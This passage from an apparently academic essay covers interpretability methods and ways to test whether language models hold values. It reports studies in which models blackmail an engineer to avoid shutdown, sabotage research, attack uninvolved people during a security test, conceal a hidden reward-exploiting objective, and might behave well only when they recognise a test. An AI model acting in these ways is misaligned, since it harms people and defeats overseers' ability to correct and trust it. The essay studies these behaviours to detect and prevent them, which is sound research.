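In a real model, the copies may be in different layers, and some may appear only after the intervention. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive on a task but take over when a researcher disables another component. This is why Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after amnesic probing doesn't establish that the information is unused. One remedy is to remove several copies at once, but even ten possible locations give 1,023 combinations to try.

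### Pathways that are normally dormant

A positive result can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three internal units. Given a number x, units 1 and 3 hold x and unit 2 holds 0. The output is

2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3)

which equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a connection, but it is always 0. All the work is done by unit 3.

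With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and by 0 in unit 2, so the patch adds 2 to each, and the units hold (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. This makes the direction look like the place where the network stores its input, even though it combines unit 1, which does not affect the output, with unit 2, which is normally zero.

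Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the language model GPT-2. Given text saying that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave some milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". A direction in one layer appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are common and explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing parameters that don't store it. They don't reject patching altogether, and in another part of GPT-2 they found a direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role.

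Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how networks spread information across units, and a good method ought to find them. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the suspect directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model gets the task right 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and say their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as about 85%.

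Wu and colleagues' third objection concerns the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect a misleading direction. The test drops the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and checks whether the patch still works. When Wu and colleagues apply it to unit 3, which is certainly the right place to look, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a sound direction.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1, as is normal in patching, after dropping part of it has shortened it. Without rescaling, the test gives 1.8 for unit 3 and 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the misleading one looks better. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but working through the patch gives an output of 5 for both. Either way, the test fails to identify the misleading direction, which supports their doubts about the test,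 although a three-unit network with a single output is a very special case.

The word "illusion" matters little to the question of use, because both groups agree that the patch changes the output and that unit 3 carries the signal in a normal run. A developer who wants to control a model might accept any direction that works, but someone who wants to know what the model relies on also has to check that the direction varies in ordinary runs and affects the output there. Similarly, Barez and colleagues accept steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour) as evidence of causal influence, but not on its own as an explanation of the mechanism.

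### Several explanations for one effect

Even a genuine effect may have more than one correct description. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. One could say that the network copies the first x to the output while the other two terms cancel, or that it copies the last x while the first two cancel. Both descriptions predict the same output for every input, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

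A close match between an explanation and a network's activations is weak evidence for the explanation unless the translation between activations and concepts is simple. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a researcher who allows a complicated enough translation can make almost any explanation fit almost any network, including one with random parameters.

With principles, the ambiguity is usually about what the patched activations represent. If a patch from a "be concise" run makes a reply shorter, the activations might represent concision, but they might also represent informality, a user in a hurry, or a general tendency to stop early. Barez and colleagues recommend testing for specificity by checking whether the same patch changes behaviours it shouldn't affect. If it also makes the model drop safety warnings that the user needs, the activations don't represent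 only concision. A researcher could then look for cases where the rival explanations predict different replies, such as a formal request for a short answer.

### Mutual information as the outcome of an intervention

Nothing prevents a researcher from combining the two approaches and measuring mutual information after an intervention. In all three of the two-activation networks, A shares 1 bit with the reply in ordinary use, because the prompt determines both. Suppose the researcher instead sets A by a coin flip, whatever the prompt says, and leaves B alone. The mutual information between A and the reply, with the prompt held fixed, is now:

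- 0.5 bits if the reply is short when A or B is 1, because A decides the reply under "be thorough" and makes no difference under "be concise"
- 0.5 bits if both must be 1, because A decides the reply under "be concise" only
- 0 bits if the network ignores A

The coin flip distinguishes the two networks that respond to A from the one that doesn't, which neither removing A nor patching it could do alone. It works because the coin can be linked to the reply only through A.

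*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, could report a deliberate change to its activations.

1. For each of nine concepts, including truth, fear, bread and programming, they found a direction that separates prompts about the concept from neutral prompts.
2. They added one of these directions to the middle layers while the model processed an opening exchange. The wording of the exchange was the same for every concept.
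3. They stopped adding it.
4. They asked the model which concept they had injected, and gave it a numbered list in shuffled order. They recorded how probable each number was as an answer.

The researchers injected each concept equally often, so the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer could be at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With an accurate description of the procedure in the prompt, the mutual information was 0.61 bits. Adding a document arguing that models can introspect raised it to 1.05 bits. The highest value across 24 versions of the prompt was 1.66 bits, for a poetic description followed by a text on introspection in human psychology.

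The text was identical in this experiment, so differences in the answers must come from the injected directions. Some information about the injection remained in the model's stored activations for the opening exchange, and the model used it when processing the question. An observational measurement couldn't support the same conclusion, because if a probe finds "truth" in a model's activations and the model then talks about truth, the prompt may have caused both.

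But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took these figures from layer 62 of 64, by converting the activations there directly into probabilities for the next word. The mutual information dropped sharply in the last two layers, so the model's answers contained less information about the injected concept. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model identified programming and truth more than 95% of the time but almost never identified cats or bread. It chose "death" less often when the researchers had injected death (6%) than on average (11%). Mutual information can be high despite such errors, because consistent mistakes raise it just as correct answers do.

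The result also doesn't show that the model recognised the injection as an injection. Critics have argued that such experiments show only that the effects of the added direction persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They note that mutual information was highest under prompts where the model was no better than chance at saying whether anything had been injected. An injected direction might also work through a normally dormant pathway, in which case the model can respond to such a signal but doesn't usually depend on one.

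The design would transfer easily to principles. A researcher could find directions for "be concise" and "be thorough", leave both instructions out of the prompt, flip a coin to decide which direction to add, and measure how much information the replies carry about the coin flip, which is at most 1 bit. Repeating the test with two random directions of the same magnitude would show how much of the score comes from disturbing the model at all. The average length of the replies would show whether the "be concise" direction had made them shorter or longer.

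## Testing whether a used principle is held as a value

An intervention can show that a direction in a model's activations affects its replies to a set of test requests. The fifth premise requires more, because the same direction might have no effect in other situations. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse to write fake product reviews, and shifting its activations along one direction can make it either write the reviews or refuse. The model may have acquired a general concern for honesty, or only a habit of refusing to write fake reviews. To find out, someone has to test it in a different situation, such as one where it has written a program that fails its tests and must report the result.

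The fine-tuning examples may not determine which of the two the model has learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

### A test for each mark

The definition of an internalized value has four criteria, and each needs its own test. The last column of the table shows how a model without the value could pass that test.

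| Mark | Test | Another way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the prompt | Delete the principle from the prompt and send ordinary requests where breaking it would be convenient | The requests themselves hint at the principle |
| Carries over | Hold out whole kinds of situation, as well as individual examples | The new situations resemble the old ones on the surface |
| Withstands pressure | Tell the model to do the opposite, or make its task easier if it does | The model ignores instructions in general |
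| Drives choices | Set the principle against something else the model favours, and intervene on its activations | The intervention shifts many values at once |

Controls can rule out some of these alternatives. If a model stays honest in 90% of cases when instructed to lie in the system message, the experimenter should also test a system message instructing it to answer in French. If the model ignores that instruction just as often, system messages probably have little effect on it. For the first test, the control is the same model before training, which may already have been just as honest.

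The last row includes conflicts because a model that tells the truth only when nothing is at stake hasn't chosen honesty over anything else. Two models can be equally honest about the boiling point of water, but when a user asks for a reference that exaggerates a friend's qualifications, one may write it and the other refuse.

### Which of two values wins

Che and Wu wrote requests that set two values against each other without naming either. In one, a user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café but hasn't been there yet, so helpfulness conflicts with honesty. They used 259 requests covering ten pairs of values, and another 120 covering six pairs of "protective" values, such as honesty and privacy. A judging model scored each reply from −100 to 100 for how far it favoured one value over the other, and this score is the reply's margin.

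Their method for reading a priority from activations has three steps.

1. For each pair of values, fit a linear readout that predicts the margin from the activations. Its weights define a direction.
2. Find the axis that the directions for the different pairs have most in common.
3. Give each value a number, called its loading, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction points along the axis.

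The predicted margin between values i and j is then

m = (λ_i − λ_j) z

where λ_i and λ_j are the loadings and z is the position of the current activations on the axis. With made-up loadings of 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.3 for honesty and −0.4 for helpfulness, a request that puts the model at z = 2 gives a margin of 1.8 for harmlessness over helpfulness and 1.4 for honesty over helpfulness. At z = −2, both reverse. A readout with one axis therefore can't represent a state that favours harmlessness over helpfulness but helpfulness over honesty. Adding a second axis changed the prediction scores by at most 0.017.

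The loadings are not the model's ranking of values, because z changes with every request. The readout predicts which value will win this time.

The loadings do allow a prediction for a pair whose outcomes the method has not used. Che and Wu left out each eligible pair in turn and built its readout from the others. The prompts stated which value should come first, so they scored the readout separately for each version of the instruction to avoid crediting it for detecting the instruction. When applied to the whole reply, the readout scored 0.69 to 0.81 on average in five models, where 0.5 is chance. It did nearly as well as readouts trained on the pair itself when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, but worse on conflicts between protective values. When they extrapolated from the first ten pairs to new ones, the method got the order wrong for honesty and privacy and for fairness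 and privacy.

The reversed instructions also provide a rough test of pressure, although Che and Wu used them for a different purpose. On three pairs in the Qwen2.5 models, a predictor given only which value the prompt put first predicted violations with a score of 0.69 to 0.72. A model that breaks the instruction 60% of the time in one direction and 20% in the other would produce a score of 0.71. The models evidently favoured one value in each pair, and an explicit instruction didn't fully override this.

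For steering, Che and Wu calculated directions differently, by comparing a model's activations across several replies to the same request and relating them to the replies' margins. While the model reads a request and writes its reply, the program fixes the amount of the direction u in its activations h:

h becomes h + (α − u·h)u

A positive α should favour one value and a negative α the other. The researchers found the directions in replies written with a constitution in the prompt, then applied them to new requests with no stated priority. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Positive margins favour the first value, which Che and Wu's constitution ranks higher. The swing is the difference in margin between pushing towards that value and pushing away from it.

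| Conflict | Margin without steering | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or autonomy | −71.5 | 85.7 |
| Wellbeing or autonomy | −71.6 | 78.0 |
| Non-manipulation or helpfulness | −28.8 | 77.2 |
| Harmlessness or helpfulness | 2.9 | 71.3 |
| Harmlessness or autonomy | −32.6 | 49.6 |
| Compliance or helpfulness | 6.2 | 49.5 |
| Honesty or helpfulness | −49.8 | 41.6 |
| Transparency or helpfulness | −52.5 | 39.2 |
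| Fairness or helpfulness | −43.0 | 18.0 |
| Honesty or wellbeing | −11.0 | 14.9 |

The middle column shows the model's unprompted defaults. In eight of the ten conflicts, the model favoured the value that the constitution ranks lower. Nobody had trained it on that constitution, so this isn't a failure, but a prompted mutual information estimate leaves out these defaults. Each figure rests on about 40 replies and has no error bars, so small differences between rows mean little.

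The reading and steering results broadly agree. Steering has the weakest effect for honesty against wellbeing, the only conflict in the table that involves neither helpfulness nor autonomy, and the readouts also worked less well on such conflicts. But this is only one pair, and fairness against helpfulness was nearly as hard to steer. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model relies on the direction the readout uses, because the two methods calculate their directions differently.

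A bigger problem is that the directions are not very specific to the conflicts they came from. When Che and Wu steered each conflict with directions from the other nine, the margin still moved by more than 10 points the intended way in 86% of the 90 combinations. A single axis shared by all the pairs worked about as well on average (52.1 points) as directions fitted to each pair (50.4). Strengthening privacy in this model would therefore probably strengthen honesty and fairness too. The axis may represent something broad, such as restraint as opposed to going along with the user. It isn't simply refusal, because removing a direction associated with refusing left most of the readout's accuracy intact.

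Che and Wu say they have established "predictive structure and behavioral sensitivity", and that identifying the model's own mechanism would take causal tests that separate a change in priorities from a change in reply quality. They wrote the requests themselves, relied on a single judge and steered one layer of one model. They also scored the readouts only on replies that clearly favored one value, which excluded more than half of the Qwen replies about conflicts between protective values. They did not test conflicts among several values at once or priorities that shift during a conversation.

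### Training on the test and training on reasons

Che and Wu's requests all came from the same small group of writers, so they provide little evidence about whether a value carries over to very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. It comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had found that models, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

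The researchers measured this with three "honeypots", scenarios in which a model could achieve a goal unethically by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of runs. Its initial training had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the training data can't have included descriptions of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of data.

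| Fine-tuning data | Size (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the honeypots, the model itself has to act. If the training had taught only a habit, it should have carried over poorly from giving advice to acting, but the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test.

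The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

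A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have rated the 85-million-token model and the advice model equally. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the first model's training is risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves much of the problem.

They attribute the success of the advice data to the reasoning it contains. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote each one with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely better than with no training, so the format alone did little. But rewriting may have changed other things about the answers too, so it is harder to say whether the reasons themselves made the difference.

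In another set of experiments, the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat data. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. However, that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which is a less demanding test than rewarding the model for breaking the rules.

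Kutasov and colleagues recognise that a model might learn to recite a constitution without internalizing it. Among models trained on different amounts of constitutional documents, they found that those with better recall of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". This is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational. Training on more documents could improve both recall and behaviour without the better recall causing the better behaviour.

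Two other results suggest that the values were partly tied to a name. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the documents, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A developer who tested only under the name Claude would overestimate how far the training had generalized.

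Training a model to do well on a test can also improve its behavior outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery, by improving scores on several public benchmarks at once for each problem. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed with a trick specific to one of them.

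The general picture is still mixed. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, which also came from Anthropic, and so presumably took that paper's successes into account.

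### Principles a model can state

A model may also state a principle that doesn't govern what it does. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking at the UK AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead with the attack even in versions where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. Other models showed the same inconsistency, mostly to a lesser extent.

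Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They didn't test this explanation, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also found that the model often didn't consider the harm during the task, or dismissed it with poor arguments that the people were simulated.

Measurements based on what models say may not show how they act. Imagine two copies of a model, one trained to avoid harm and the other trained to disregard it. When asked whether an attack would be acceptable, the first always says no and the second always says yes, but both attack when given a long task. The mutual information between training and response is 1 bit if the experimenter uses the question and 0 bits if they use the task. Both figures are correct, but only the 0-bit figure concerns the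 behaviour that would worry a developer.

A model absorbed in a task may not think of the principle until the question brings it to mind. An experimenter could check by asking the question partway through the task and then letting the model continue. If the model stops, the principle was available but inactive. If it answers that the attack is harmful and carries on, something else outweighed the principle. Either way, the principle did not guide the model's choices without a reminder, so the first mark is missing.

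### A model with a known objective

All these tests would be easier to trust if researchers had tried them on a model whose objective they already knew. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores replies but has flaws the trained model can exploit. The researchers wanted their model to exploit these flaws in general, even at the user's expense.

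They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained it to exploit all but five of the flaws. The model exploited those five as well, which it should not have done if it had learned only a collection of habits. This is good evidence that it had learned something closer to a general aim of pleasing the reward model. It already knew about the five flaws from the documents, and its willingness to act on such knowledge carried over from the flaws it was trained to exploit.

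The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, failed. Questioning the model may therefore not be enough when it has reason to conceal what it is doing.

The same design would work for a principle such as honesty. A researcher could build one model with a general aim of honesty and another with a list of honest habits, ensuring that both behave identically in the training situations. Any proposed test of internalization, including a mutual information estimate, should tell them apart. A test that works on models built for this purpose might still fail on a value that developed in some other way.

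### Grading the evidence

No finite set of tests can prove that a model holds a value. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar conversations. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% score they measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on the honeypots does not guarantee safety in every situation.

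More tests also don't help if the model behaves well because someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its developers want while pursuing a different aim. Such a model could pass every behavioural test that it recognises as a test.

The objection rules out certainty, but some evidence is still stronger than other evidence. A test is informative to the extent that a model without the value would fail it. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is four times as likely to have only a habit of refusing to write fake reviews as it is to value honesty. Another request for a fake review wouldn't change those odds, because either kind of model would refuse 95% of the time. Testing whether the model reports a failed program could change them. If a model that values honesty would pass 80% of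 the time and one with only the habit would pass 20% of the time, a pass is four times as likely from the honest model and makes the odds even.

A second test of the same kind adds less, because a model that passed the first by some shortcut may pass the second the same way. Ten different kinds of situation therefore give more evidence than a thousand versions of one. Failures are also evidence, and a developer shouldn't explain them away too readily. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

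Research on beliefs has a more developed way of grading how deeply a model holds them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and used three criteria to judge how deeply the models believed them: whether the model applied the fact in related contexts several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged or when examining its own answers, and whether its activations represented the fact in the same way as things it already knew. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing parameters directly produced shallow beliefs. Training on synthetic documents often produced deep ones, although beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

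Each criterion has a counterpart for values. A researcher could check whether a trained principle affects choices unlike those in training, whether it persists despite arguments and instructions against it, and whether the model represents it in the same way as values it had before. The results would form a profile, which is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model has internalized the principle.

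But beliefs and values differ in ways that affect the grading. A model can believe everything its constitution says about honesty and still lie. A deep belief in a fact should also persist in every context where the fact matters, but a value can properly give way to another value. A model that reveals a secret to save someone's life may still value privacy, so an auditor needs to decide beforehand in which conflicts the value should take priority.
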